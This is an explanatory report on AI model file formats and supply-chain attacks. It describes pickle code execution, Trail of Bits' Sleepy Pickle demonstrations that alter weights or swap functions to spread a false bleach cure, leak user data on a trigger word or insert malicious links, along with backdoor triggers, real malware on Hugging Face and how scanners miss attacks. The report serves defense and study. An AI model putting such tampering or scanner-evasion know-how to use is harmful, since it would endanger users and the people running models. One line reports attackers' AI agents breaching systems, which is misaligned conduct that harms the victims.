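# Model file formats and tampering with the behavior of deployed AI systems

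## What a model file contains and how it can be tampered with

An AI model that people can download is a set of files. Most of their bulk is weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns input into useful output. A small language model has about a billion weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. A model whose weights the public can download is called an open-weight model. Developers usually release these models through a model hub, a website where people publish and download models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted over two million models by late 2025 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025).

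Each time a model file changes hands, someone could alter it. A person who can edit the file may be able to change the model's responses to users and, with some file formats, can also run software on the computer that opens it. These two dangers need different remedies, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the files contain and how software reads them.

A running model exists in the computer's memory as a program object, a collection of layers, settings and functions that refer to one another. Serialization writes that object to a file, and deserialization, or loading, rebuilds it in memory. As Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, developers save trained models so that nobody who obtains the file has to train the model again. Functions and custom layers are harder to write to a file than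 numbers, and file formats handle them in two ways. Some formats describe the model as data and leave the loading software to build the object. Others store instructions for rebuilding it, which the loading software carries out.

### The parts of a model artifact

A downloaded model usually has several parts, which together form the model artifact. Changing any of them can change the output.

The weights are stored in arrays of numbers called tensors, each with a name, a shape and a numerical type. Editing the weights changes the model's behavior directly, but a person reading the numbers can tell almost nothing about what an edit does. The configuration holds the settings that software needs to use the tensors, such as the number of layers, the maximum text length and the method for tracking word order. A wrong setting changes what the model computes, even if the weights stay the same.

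A language model receives text as numbers. The tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens, replaces each with a number from a fixed list, and turns the model's numerical output back into text. If someone swapped two entries in the list, the model would receive one word where the user had typed another. Programs can also split text differently without any tampering. ggml, a project for running models on ordinary computers, warns in its GGUF file format specification that programs using the tokenizer data inside the file may split text less accurately than the model's original tokenizer.

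Before tokenization, a small program called the chat template turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. It marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains that it also handles content such as descriptions of the tools a model may call and the results those tools return. Most users never see the text that the template adds to the model's input.

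Some artifacts also include ordinary code. When the common software libraries do not support a model's design, its publisher ships Python files with the weights, and that code runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model. PyTorch is the main software framework for building models, and its *Security Policy* recommends distributing weights and Python code separately and tells users to be careful about who wrote the code.

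The last part is the computation graph, which records the operations that lead from input to output, such as multiplying by one array, adding another, and passing the result to the next layer. Some artifacts, including GGUF files, don't contain a graph, though ggml lists it as a possible future extension. The program that runs a GGUF file must supply its own implementation of the model's design, so the output depends on that program as well as on the file.

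### From the developer to the user

Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, is a convenient example of how these parts reach users, because many people run copies of it that Meta did not make.

While Meta is training the model, anyone who can write to the training data, the training code or the storage for intermediate versions can alter the result, and the alteration passes into every later copy. Once Meta uploads the files to Hugging Face, someone who has stolen the credentials for Meta's account or has access to Hugging Face's systems can also change them.

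Many users want a model in a different format from the one the developer published, so a person or service converts it. Whoever does this has complete control over what the new file contains. An honest converter can also be compromised. For example, Hugging Face ran an online service that converted models to safetensors, a format that holds only weights and a short description of them. According to The Hacker News' *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), the security company HiddenLayer found that an attacker could take over this service using a malicious model and then hijack any model that other users submitted.

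Conversion is often combined with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. Llama 3.2 1B has roughly 1.2 billion weights, which take up about 2.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 0.6 gigabytes, plus some overhead, at 4 bits. The usual method divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale factor *s* for each block and a small whole number *q* for each weight. The software then approximates each weight as *s* × *q*. For example, if a block has the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.70 and a scale of 0.1, the file stores 1, −3, 0 and 7, and the model runs with 0.1, −0.3, 0 and 0.7. Every quantized model therefore differs slightly from its original, and the person who quantizes it controls those differences.

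The person who repackages a model is often a stranger to both the developer and the user. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune (train further) and repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that republishes models for local use, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4 percent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 9.6 percent. One 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B alone accounted for 1.0 percent.

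The user now picks a copy and downloads it from the hub or a company's internal mirror. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists typosquatting among the tricks that attackers have brought over from ordinary software. They publish under a name that a hurried user will mistake for a well-known one. Casey and colleagues also consider an attacker who intercepts the file in transit. After the download, the administrator of the machine that runs the model, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can replace the file on disk, edit the chat template, or change the weights in memory once they have loaded.

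### The main formats

The table below shows what the common formats store and whether loading them can run code. It draws mainly on the comparison in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) and on the frameworks' documentation. Pickle, in the top row, is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file consists of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the objects.

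| Format | What it stores | Can loading run code? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch files based on pickle | Weights alone, or the whole model object and its training state | Yes, unless the user loads the file with a restricted loader |
| Keras and H5 | Weights alone, or weights with the model's design and training settings | Yes, for complete models that embed custom functions; not by design for weights alone |
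| TorchScript | Python source files and pickle files | It can carry code, which runs at loading or when the model runs |
| SavedModel (TensorFlow) | Computation graph, weights and optional extra files | Yes; the graph is a program |
| ONNX | Computation graph built from a limited set of operations, weights, descriptive metadata | Not by design, though researchers rate it differently |
| safetensors | Arrays of weights and a short description of each | No |
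| GGUF | Weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template | Not for the weights; the chat template is a program that runs later, when the software prepares a prompt |

The table's information on TorchScript comes from *PAIT TCHST 301*, a description of suspicious code in TorchScript files by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. PyTorch's *TorchScript* documentation now lists the format as deprecated and directs developers to a successor.

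Published ratings of these formats contradict one another, partly because they use "safe" to mean different things. A comparison in the Safetensors documentation rates both H5 and SavedModel as safe, in the sense that someone can use a randomly downloaded file and expect it not to run arbitrary code. But TensorFlow's security guidance, which should be authoritative on TensorFlow's own format, describes models as programs and tells users to assume that loading an untrusted SavedModel "effectively executes arbitrary code". Digregorio and colleagues conclude the same about SavedModel and about complete models in H5. A format can be unsafe even if its files contain no Python code. SavedModel stores its graph in a structured data format, but the operations that the graph can call are powerful enough to do harm.

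ONNX is harder to classify. Casey and colleagues mark it unsafe because an attacker can place code in the metadata. In their scenario, however, the model file alone is not enough to cause damage, because the victim must also load that metadata, perhaps with a script the attacker supplies. Kellas and colleagues think attackers could abuse ONNX in specific settings, but they know of no real attack that did so.

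The loading software matters as much as the file format. PyTorch can open a pickle-based file with a restricted loader, which permits only a fixed set of operations, and recent versions do so by default. GitHub's advisory *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a crafted file corrupt memory despite this restriction. Digregorio and colleagues examined loading mechanisms that are advertised as secure and restore complete models. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a file run arbitrary code, and concluded that choosing a particular file format cannot guarantee safe loading.

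Publishers have been moving toward formats that hold only data. Safetensors is now the default on the Hugging Face hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 percent of 10,023 similarly popular repositories. Part of the gap exists because *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, which leaves out older pickle files that people still download.

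### Attacks on the computer and attacks on the behavior

A host compromise is an attack in which a model file runs code on the computer that loads it. Behavioral tampering is an unauthorized change to the model's outputs or actions. Either can happen without the other.

Suppose a shop uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. An employee might download a pickle-based copy that contains an attacker's code. When loaded, the file sends the shop's passwords to the attacker and then rebuilds the model from its original weights. The attacker now controls the computer, but customers still get the answers the original model would have given. Alternatively, the employee might download a safetensors copy whose weights somebody has retrained to tell customers they have no right to a refund when they do. Loading this file runs no code, so the passwords are safe.

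A tool that searches model files for suspicious code could catch the file with password-stealing code, but not the retrained copy, which contains no such code. Test questions about refunds would expose the retrained copy, but the model in the password-stealing file would answer them all correctly.

Code that runs during loading can alter the model in memory, so a host compromise may lead to behavioral tampering. Stored values can occasionally harm the host too. TensorFlow's guidance describes a program that uses a value from a saved model to decide which file on the computer to open. Whoever controls that value influences what the program reads or writes, even though the file holding it contains no instructions.

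The false refund answers would be discovered quickly, because every customer who asked would receive them. A backdoor is harder to notice. It is hidden behavior that stays dormant until a chosen condition, called the trigger, appears. A trigger might be an unusual phrase, a topic, or a pattern in an image. If the shop's assistant denied refunds only to customers who mentioned one particular product, a tester who never mentioned it would find nothing wrong. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 200* describes backdoors of this kind in the computation graphs of SavedModel files. The model behaves as expected on normal inputs, so its user learns of the problem only if the odd behavior appears. Backdoors can also be in the weights or the chat template, and wherever they are, good behavior on ordinary inputs is no evidence against them.

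### Inert files and unaltered files

Safetensors is recommended over pickle because the format is inert, meaning that loading the weights doesn't run any code. An inert format doesn't guarantee integrity, meaning that the file is exactly the one somebody approved, although the two properties are easy to confuse.

A pickle-based file can run code when it loads even if nobody has tampered with it. If a user confirms that every byte of a download matches the copy a laboratory published, loading the file still executes the instructions inside, so the user's safety depends on whether the laboratory deserves trust. Conversely, in HiddenLayer's attack on the conversion service, a hijacked model could leave the service as a proper safetensors file, which runs no code when it loads, but with different weights from those the owner had submitted.

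Inertness and integrity are properties of individual files. Kellas and colleagues observe that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the same repository, so a program may still load the pickle file even when an inert one is available. Integrity means only that a file hasn't changed since the developer approved it. If someone planted a backdoor during training and the developer approved the model without noticing, a perfect copy contains the backdoor too.

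Quantized files of the same model can differ even when no one has tampered with them, which makes it harder to define an "unaltered" file. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models there, 61 came from at least two independent publishers. In 724 of 738 groups (98.1 percent) where different publishers offered the same model at the same quantization setting, no two publishers' files were identical. The differences arose innocently, because publishers used different sample texts to decide which weights needed more precision, assigned different numerical types to some arrays, or ordered the metadata differently.

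Wang and Buyya also compared 23 pairs of files whose publishers had made different choices about such sample texts. Among the bytes that they could line up, the median pair agreed on 81 percent. A mismatch between two quantized copies is therefore normal and is not evidence of tampering, and a modest deliberate edit would not stand out among the ordinary differences. GGUF has fields for the quantizer's name and the source's address, but these are plain text that the file's creator fills in. To check whether a quantized copy is unaltered, a user needs a reference for that exact copy. The original developer can seldom provide one, having approved a different file. The copy's publisher can vouch for it with a cryptographic signature. Otherwise, someone has to repeat the conversion with the same software, settings and sample text, and compare the results.

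## How pickle files run code when a model is loaded

The instructions in a pickle file form a short program. Python loads the file by running this program in a small interpreter called the pickle machine.

The machine keeps unfinished work on a stack, which is a pile of items where it adds and removes things at the top. Some instructions put a number, a piece of text or an empty container on the stack. Others take items off, combine them and put the result back. The machine halts when it reaches a stop instruction, and the item on top of the stack is the loaded object.

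### Loading a harmless dictionary of weights

PyTorch users commonly save a model as a dictionary that pairs each weight array's name with its contents. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* gives a small example with two arrays, *a* (containing 1 and 2) and *b* (containing 3 and 4). PyTorch writes this dictionary to a zip archive, storing the raw numbers in their own files and using a pickle file to record how to rebuild the dictionary. Two arrays can share one block of numbers (one array might be every second entry of another), so the pickle file also records which block each array uses and where in the block it starts.

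Apart from some bookkeeping, loading goes like this:

1. Python creates an empty dictionary, puts it on the stack, and puts the name *a* on top.
2. It looks up PyTorch's function for rebuilding an array and puts that function on the stack.
3. It adds the details the function needs, such as the block of numbers to use, the starting point and the array's shape.
4. It takes the function and the details off the stack, runs the function, and puts the finished array in their place.
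5. It does the same for *b*.
6. It moves both names and both arrays into the dictionary, which is now the only item on the stack, and stops.

The user's program then copies the arrays into a model that it has built from its own code.

The security company Trail of Bits notes in *Never a dill moment* (2021) that the machine by itself cannot loop, choose between alternatives or do arithmetic, and that a file cannot rewrite its own instructions while they run. The danger comes from steps 2 and 4, where the machine fetches and runs an ordinary Python function, which has none of these limits.

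### Import, call and alter

Qin and colleagues sort the sensitive instructions into those that import, call or alter Python objects. An honest model may need all of them.

Van Rossum and Peters, two of Python's main developers, explain in the design document *PEP 307* (2003) that Python saves only the full name of a class or function in a pickle file, not its code. When the file is loaded, Python imports whatever has that name on the user's computer. Importing a Python module also runs the code in that module, so Trail of Bits considers an import dangerous even if the file never calls anything.

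A call runs the function that an import has fetched. Some objects are hard to save piece by piece, so Python lets a class specify a function and arguments that recreate the object. Python writes both into the file and calls the function when the file is loaded. Kellas and colleagues give the example of an array class that saves only a file name, along with a function that reads weights from that file. Without the call, the user would get back only the file name.

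Alteration changes an object that already exists. To rebuild an object, Python often creates an empty one and then fills in its settings, list items or dictionary entries, as in step 6 above. Qin and colleagues point out that the same instructions can also change objects outside the model. An attacker could use them to edit a table that another part of the program relies on.

Python comes with functions that delete files, start other programs, or run any text they receive as code. A malicious pickle file imports one of these functions and calls it with arguments the attacker chose.

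### Why a patch cannot remove the danger

The pickle machine calls functions by design, so developers can't fix this flaw by correcting a mistake, as they do with most security flaws. A call that rebuilds an array has the same form as one that deletes a file, and the machine has no way to identify the calls a user would want.

Python's developers once tried to separate safe calls from unsafe ones. The documentation for Python 1.5.2, quoted by Epler (2002) in *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module*, noted that pickle could not save code and suggested that this at least avoided "the possibility of smuggling Trojan horses into a program". That was too optimistic, because a file doesn't have to contain harmful code if it can call harmful functions already on the computer. *Security*, a chapter of the Python 2.2 manual, describes a check meant to help. Before calling a function that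 was not a class, Python looked for a mark or registration declaring it safe for loading.

In the mailing-list message *new features for 2.3?*, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), wanted to remove this check. He wrote that loading pickles from an untrusted source "is insane, and nothing can help us there". He distinguished accidental holes, where the code fails to catch bad data, from conceptual holes, which nobody could close without redesigning pickle. He had not written pickle with safety in mind and did not know which holes it had.

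Later that month van Rossum and Peters announced that Python 2.3 would drop all the safety checks. Nobody had done the long audit needed to show that the checks worked, and known bugs made them easy to bypass. The two developers argued that people are better off knowing a protocol is insecure than relying on one whose safety nobody has examined thoroughly. A warning against loading untrusted data replaced the checks.

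The ability to call functions is a conceptual hole in van Rossum's sense. A loader can close it only by refusing to rebuild some objects, as PyTorch's restricted loader does. That loader can call only the functions needed for plain dictionaries of weights and some other simple types, and it cannot import anything new while loading. This is enough for the example with *a* and *b*, but many models need more. In a sample of popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found models using 36 different functions and classes that the restricted loader refuses by default. Many came from widely used libraries such as NumPy.

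PyTorch's developers also treat the danger as part of the design. They write in their security policy that "Pytorch models are programs", and they do not count the risks of running an untrusted model as vulnerabilities in PyTorch.

### Warnings from 2011 onward

Python's manual continued to warn against untrusted pickles, but many programmers did not know how serious the problem was. In March 2011, *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"*, a post on the programming blog Made of Bugs, described a project that loaded pickles sent to it over the network. The author asked some friends about this and found that few realized how easy such a service was to attack.

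In August 2011, Marco Slaviero gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on what an attacker could do after finding a program that loaded untrusted pickles. According to the abstract, *Sour Pickles* (Black Hat USA, 2011), the attacks published until then had been toy examples. *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011), from Slaviero's firm, SensePost, lists demonstrations against typical web applications, peer-to-peer software and a piece of security software, but none against a machine learning model.

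These attacks relied on developers carelessly letting their programs load strangers' data. In machine learning, deliberately loading strangers' pickles became normal because researchers shared trained models as pickle files.

In 2021, Trail of Bits released Fickling, a tool that translates a pickle file into an equivalent Python program that a person can read. Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which works out what each instruction would do without making the calls, so inspecting a malicious file does not run its code. The results of Fickling's safety check still take judgment to interpret. When Trail of Bits ran the check on a harmless list of basic Python values, the output was that it had found no overtly unsafe code but that the file might still be unsafe.

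Fickling can also add code to a pickle file. Trail of Bits used this to build a PyTorch model that, when loaded, listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. The company was particularly concerned about cloud services that run customers' models. If such a service did not isolate its customers' jobs from each other, one customer could use a malicious model to steal another customer's model.

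Trail of Bits took these concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and of PyTorch Hub, a site for sharing models, and recommended a safer file format. Two days later the maintainers replied that they would consider adding more warnings. They reviewed submitted models for quality and usefulness but did not carefully audit the code or check the publishers' backgrounds, and they held users responsible for deciding which models to trust. Trail of Bits considered this inadequate because an attacker could put malicious code in the model file and leave the published source code clean. A user who read the source code carefully would still miss the attack.

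*Backdooring Pickles*, a talk given eleven years after Slaviero's, is subtitled "A decade only made things worse". PyTorch has since made its restricted loader the default, starting with version 2.6, though its documents differ on how far to rely on it. The security policy for that version describes the loader as "secure to our knowledge". A more recent version's manual page for the loading function, *torch.load*, still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

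### TorchScript and Keras Lambda layers

TorchScript, another PyTorch format, has also allowed code to run at loading. It saves a model as a program, so its files contain code by design. The program can run without Python, which lets a company train a model in Python and then run it in a C++ program, as PyTorch suggests for speed. PyTorch's maintainers stopped the restricted loader from passing files on to the TorchScript loader, and PyTorch (2026) deprecated the format in version 2.10 in favor of the tool torch.export.

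Keras is a library for building neural networks out of ready-made layers. Developers who need something those layers don't do can insert their own Python function with a Lambda layer. Keras can save that function with the model, so someone else can replace it with a harmful one and redistribute the model.

CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) reports that the maintainers responded by adding a safe mode to Keras in version 2.13. It is on by default and refuses to load Lambda layers from files in Keras's newest format, but it did not cover the older SavedModel and H5 formats. Google did not regard the issue as a vulnerability, because it had already told users in TensorFlow's documentation that models are programs. The CERT Coordination Center, which publicizes software flaws, issued its advisory anyway so that users would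 upgrade. It doubted that the many newcomers to machine learning had understood the documentation, since they might reasonably expect a model only to compute predictions.

Safe mode has needed further repairs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of security flaws, reports that H5 files could still run code in Keras 3 versions before 3.11.3, even with safe mode on. The entry appeared seventeen months after the CERT Coordination Center described the same gap in Keras 2. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) describes a different flaw, in version 3.14.0. If a program had not set safe mode either way, the guard on Lambda layers behaved as if the user had turned safe mode off. Once a format can carry code, a safety check has to cover every route by which a program might load it, and developers tend to miss some. Python's developers ran into the same difficulty in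 2003.

### Changing the model during loading

Code in a pickle file runs in the same process as the model, so it can change the model as well as the user's files. Trail of Bits mentioned this possibility in 2021 and developed it into an attack called Sleepy Pickle in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024).

The attack aimed to harm a model's users through the model itself. Attackers who run code on a stranger's computer do not know in advance what it will be able to do there. A firewall may stop the code from sending data out, and an isolated environment may keep it away from valuable files. But the model is sure to be present, because loading the file also loads the model.

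Sleepy Pickle can change a model by overwriting some of its weights in memory or by replacing the functions that pass text into the model and results out of it. Python lets a running program swap one function for another, so the rest of the program calls the replacement as if it were the original.

Trail of Bits built three demonstrations. The first used GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers adapted a published method for editing individual facts in a model, and prepared a small change to the weights that made GPT-2-XL treat drinking bleach as a cure for flu. They added code to the model's pickle file that made this change during loading. The addition increased the file's size by less than 0.1 percent. The code checked the computer's time zone and made the change only in certain time zones, so a tester elsewhere could load the same file as the victim and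 examine a model with its original weights.

In the second demonstration, the researchers replaced the function that runs the model and left the weights unchanged. The new function recorded the private text that users submitted, for example to a service that summarizes meetings. When an input contained a secret word, the model's output included everything recorded so far. An attacker could collect the data as an ordinary customer by submitting a document that contained the word. According to Trail of Bits, firewalls and leak-detection tools would not prevent this because the data leaves through the service's normal interface.

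The third demonstration targeted applications that summarize web pages. Replacement code added malicious links to the summaries, and readers are likely to trust these links because they appear to come from the application.

Trail of Bits showed that each attack could work, but did not report how often it succeeded or how well the altered models performed on other tasks. The second and third demonstrations also show that checking the weights is not enough, because a service can steal data or insert malicious links even when every weight in memory matches the approved model.

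The exploit changes the model only after loading, so the weights stored in the malicious pickle file are the originals, and comparing only those would reveal nothing. But the file also contains extra instructions, so if the user has a trustworthy copy of the original file, comparing the two byte by byte will show that they differ. Trail of Bits wrote that a static comparison cannot reveal the changes, and that the exploit leaves no trace on disk. The first claim holds only for a comparison of the weights, and the second leaves out the malicious file, which is itself on the disk.

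### Surviving when the user saves the model again

Users often train a downloaded model further and save the result. The new file would normally leave out the attacker's loading code, and Trail of Bits acknowledged in the second part of *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) that this would probably defeat Sleepy Pickle. Altered weights could partly survive, since the user would be saving whatever weights were in memory, but replaced functions would usually disappear.

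Sticky Pickle was a variant designed to get around this. When the victim saved the compromised model as a new pickle file, the malicious code copied itself into that file. The attack could then spread to later versions of the model and to anyone who received them. A company might train and save a model on its own computers and unknowingly publish an attacker's code under its own name. Saving the weights in a data-only format would exclude the code but preserve any harmful changes already made to the weights.

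Trail of Bits also disguised the code and varied it between infected files. The company claimed that the code would be difficult or perhaps impossible to identify as dangerous by scanning the file without running it, but reported no tests against a range of scanners. Its advice was also inconsistent. The first part of the work calls scanners and restricted loaders ineffective against determined attackers, while the second recommends scanning with Fickling if a user cannot avoid pickle. Both parts put more emphasis on moving to safetensors.

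### Tampering with a clean model from another file

Trail of Bits observed that a malicious pickle file with no model in it can corrupt models on the same computer if a program loads the file and the models together.

Suppose a shop runs its customer assistant from a safetensors file that is identical to the developer's original, but the same program also loads saved settings from a pickle file to which an attacker has added code. If the assistant is already in memory, the attacker's code can find and change it there. If the assistant loads later, the code can first replace the functions that the program will use to load or run it. In both cases, customers get altered answers even though the model file on disk is unchanged.

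The protection offered by a format that cannot run code therefore depends on what else the program loads. An organization that has switched its models to safetensors can still be exposed to attack through a forgotten pickle file from an older project, even a small one that nobody considers part of the model.

PyTorch recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. A sandbox can protect the shop's passwords and other files. But if the assistant runs in the same sandboxed process that loads the malicious pickle file, the attacker's code can still change the assistant's answers. To prevent this, the shop would have to load the untrusted file in a separate process and pass only plain data to the assistant.

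### The simpler attack of publishing altered weights

Trail of Bits gave two reasons for an attacker to use Sleepy Pickle rather than the seemingly simpler method of retraining a model to give false answers, uploading it to a hub and waiting for people to download it.

The company first argued that Sleepy Pickle is easier to conceal, because publishing a malicious model means publishing the code that makes it malicious, where users can find it. Sleepy Pickle changes the model only when the file loads. This argument is reasonable for models with altered code but weak for those with altered weights, which people cannot read anyway. Altered weights may even be better hidden than Sleepy Pickle, since they need no suspicious code. But Sleepy Pickle is harder to detect by comparing the stored weights with the originals, since they will match.

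The second reason is much stronger. An attacker who publishes a bad model must persuade the victim to choose it, but with Sleepy Pickle, controlling any pickle file that the victim's software loads may be enough, even if the victim chose a clean model from a reputable developer. Code can also check the computer's clock, location settings or network name and act only at one organization, whereas weights respond only to the model's input.

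An attacker who wants to mislead whoever downloads a model can therefore simply alter its weights, but a pickle file is much more useful for compromising a particular company's model after the company has chosen and checked it.

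## Malicious model files found in public, and how well defenses catch them

Sleepy Pickle was a security company's demonstration, but people have also put harmful files on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Most of what the public knows about these files comes from security companies that scan the site and publish what they find.

### What security companies found on Hugging Face

In February 2024, about 100 models on the Hugging Face hub contained harmful code, according to *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, by the software company JFrog. JFrog scans new uploads several times a day. The "backdoor" in the title refers to access to the victim's computer, not hidden behavior in a model.

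*Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article about these findings, reports that 95 percent of the models were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras models. About a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. About half could "hijack" objects on the user's device, though the article doesn't explain what the objects were.

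JFrog examined one model with a reverse shell that tried to connect to an address on a South Korean network for research institutions. Soon after that model disappeared from the hub, JFrog found a near copy whose page told people not to download it. JFrog concluded that researchers may have uploaded both, but criticized them for publishing a working attack that connected to a real server. Users complained that another model from the copy's account was dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog took the complaints to mean that the model had harmed users. JFrog also let a decoy computer full of fake secrets connect to the attacker's server. Nobody sent it any commands, and the connection ended after a day.

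It is hard to tell how many of the 100 models were real attacks. JFrog left out false alarms and counted only payloads it considered harmful. But it also wrote that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face come from researchers and bug hunters trying to show that they can make code run.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two more models with reverse shells, which Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The technique, which the company named "nullifAI", worked because the scanner and the loading software read the same file differently. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an attack, partly because neither imitated a popular model. The company had reported the models to Hugging Face on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner.

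*From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7 (last updated July 2026), describes several PyTorch files from a single Hugging Face account. Loading them downloaded and ran a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from afar. Three of the files were between 495 and 1,583 bytes long, far too small to contain a useful model. The attacker built the trojan with a tool originally meant for authorized security tests and took steps to hide the server controlling it. Criminals now use the same tool, so its presence doesn't identify who was behind the files. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files, and Rapid7 gives no number of victims.

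The fourth case had the largest apparent reach, and its harmful code was in a script rather than a model file. On May 7, 2026, HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that detects and removes personal information in text. OpenAI had released the real model only in April, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fake's page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added instructions to run the script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

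HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Two weeks earlier, another account had posted six repositories under the names of other models, containing almost the same script. There is little reason to think researchers were behind the fake, because the program collected people's passwords and sent them away. Hugging Face has removed the repository. A pickle scanner or a restricted loader would not have helped anyone who followed the instructions, because they were running an ordinary program.

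### Stolen passwords rather than altered answers

In all four cases, the code compromised the host computer by giving attackers access or stealing passwords. None of the reports describes a model that gave altered answers. The hijacked objects that JFrog reported could in principle include a model in memory, but neither account of the findings mentions one.

Behavioral tampering may be more common than these reports suggest, because the companies were searching for suspicious code and would have missed altered weights. People whose passwords are stolen often find out eventually, but a user who gets a bad answer from a tampered model will probably blame the model's ordinary mistakes. An attacker with a reverse shell could also have changed other models on the victim's machine without any of these reports recording it. Still, tampering may really be less common than password theft, since passwords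 are easy to sell and it is less obvious how to make money from a stranger's misbehaving model.

The clearest allegation that someone tampered with models themselves comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which said it dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with model training and later sued. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the sum it demanded as unusually large for such a case. According to People Matters, ByteDance alleged that the intern used an unsafe file format to put a backdoor into saved models, altered colleagues' weights and reversed training steps. TechNode reports that ByteDance said its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected. If the allegations are true, the intern used both unsafe files and altered weights against fellow researchers, rather than against people who downloaded a public model.

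Someone who broke into the Hugging Face hub could change many public models at once. In July 2026, the company disclosed that an attacker's AI agents had entered part of its systems and stolen internal credentials. It saw no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### How scanners decide, and why they err

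A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them. It collects the names of the functions and classes the file would import and compares them with a list. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, mainly looks for forbidden names. Fickling's safety check accepts only permitted names. PickleScan, the tool whose results Hugging Face displays in most detail, uses both kinds of list.

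A scanner that relies on a list of forbidden names misses anything its developers did not think to include. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 models that they or earlier researchers had classed as malicious, and it missed nine. Five called functions that were not on the list. Three fetched their harmful code only while running, so the scanner could not find it beforehand. Karlo Zanki, who analyzed the nullifAI models for ReversingLabs, considers such lists a basic measure that cannot adapt as attackers change their methods, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'*.

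A list of permitted names causes false alarms, because harmless models often need functions that are not on it. Fickling's default list contains only a few basic Python types, but most saved models also use functions from PyTorch or another machine learning library, so Fickling flags nearly every real model as suspicious.

Both kinds of list also rely on function names, which do not show what a file will use a function for. YOLO models, which find objects in images, often reconnect their detection layer with a built-in function that fetches one part of a Python object. An attack can use the same function, so a scanner that looks only at the name has to flag both uses or neither.

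Qin and colleagues collected the labels that Hugging Face had given to pickle files in popular repositories. Of 8,859 files with a scan result, Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. Another 685 had no valid result. The researchers manually inspected all 21 files marked unsafe, most of which were YOLO models, and found nothing malicious.

These labels matter because Hugging Face usually leaves a flagged file available and lets the user decide. When a third of files carry a caution and the most serious label is wrong in every case, users have good reason to stop paying attention to warnings, even correct ones like those on Rapid7's trojan files.

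A scanner can also fail before it checks anything against its list. It has to find the pickle instructions inside a larger file, and if it does this differently from the loading software, it may miss the instructions that will run, as happened with nullifAI. Qin and colleagues' test collection included seven files that other researchers had built to exploit such differences, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not analyze any of them.

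### A scanner that considers how functions are used

Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, in 2026 to reduce both kinds of error. It works in three steps:

1. DITTO lets the normal loading software find the pickle instructions, so that it examines the same ones that would run. It then takes over before any of them can do harm.
2. It works through the instructions in an imitation of the pickle machine. Where the file would import, call or alter something sensitive, DITTO puts in a placeholder and records what the file was going to do with it.
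3. It discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether they make sense as part of rebuilding a saved model.

The language model can detect that the suspicious function in a YOLO file fetches part of a detection layer and that nothing afterwards opens a file or a network connection, whereas in a malicious file it can detect that the function receives code to run. The second half of step 3 depends on the first. When the researchers gave the language model the complete record instead, false alarms rose from an average of 7 to 50.

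They tested DITTO and the three older scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | How it decides | Files it could analyze | Benign files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly forbidden names | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted names | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted names | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
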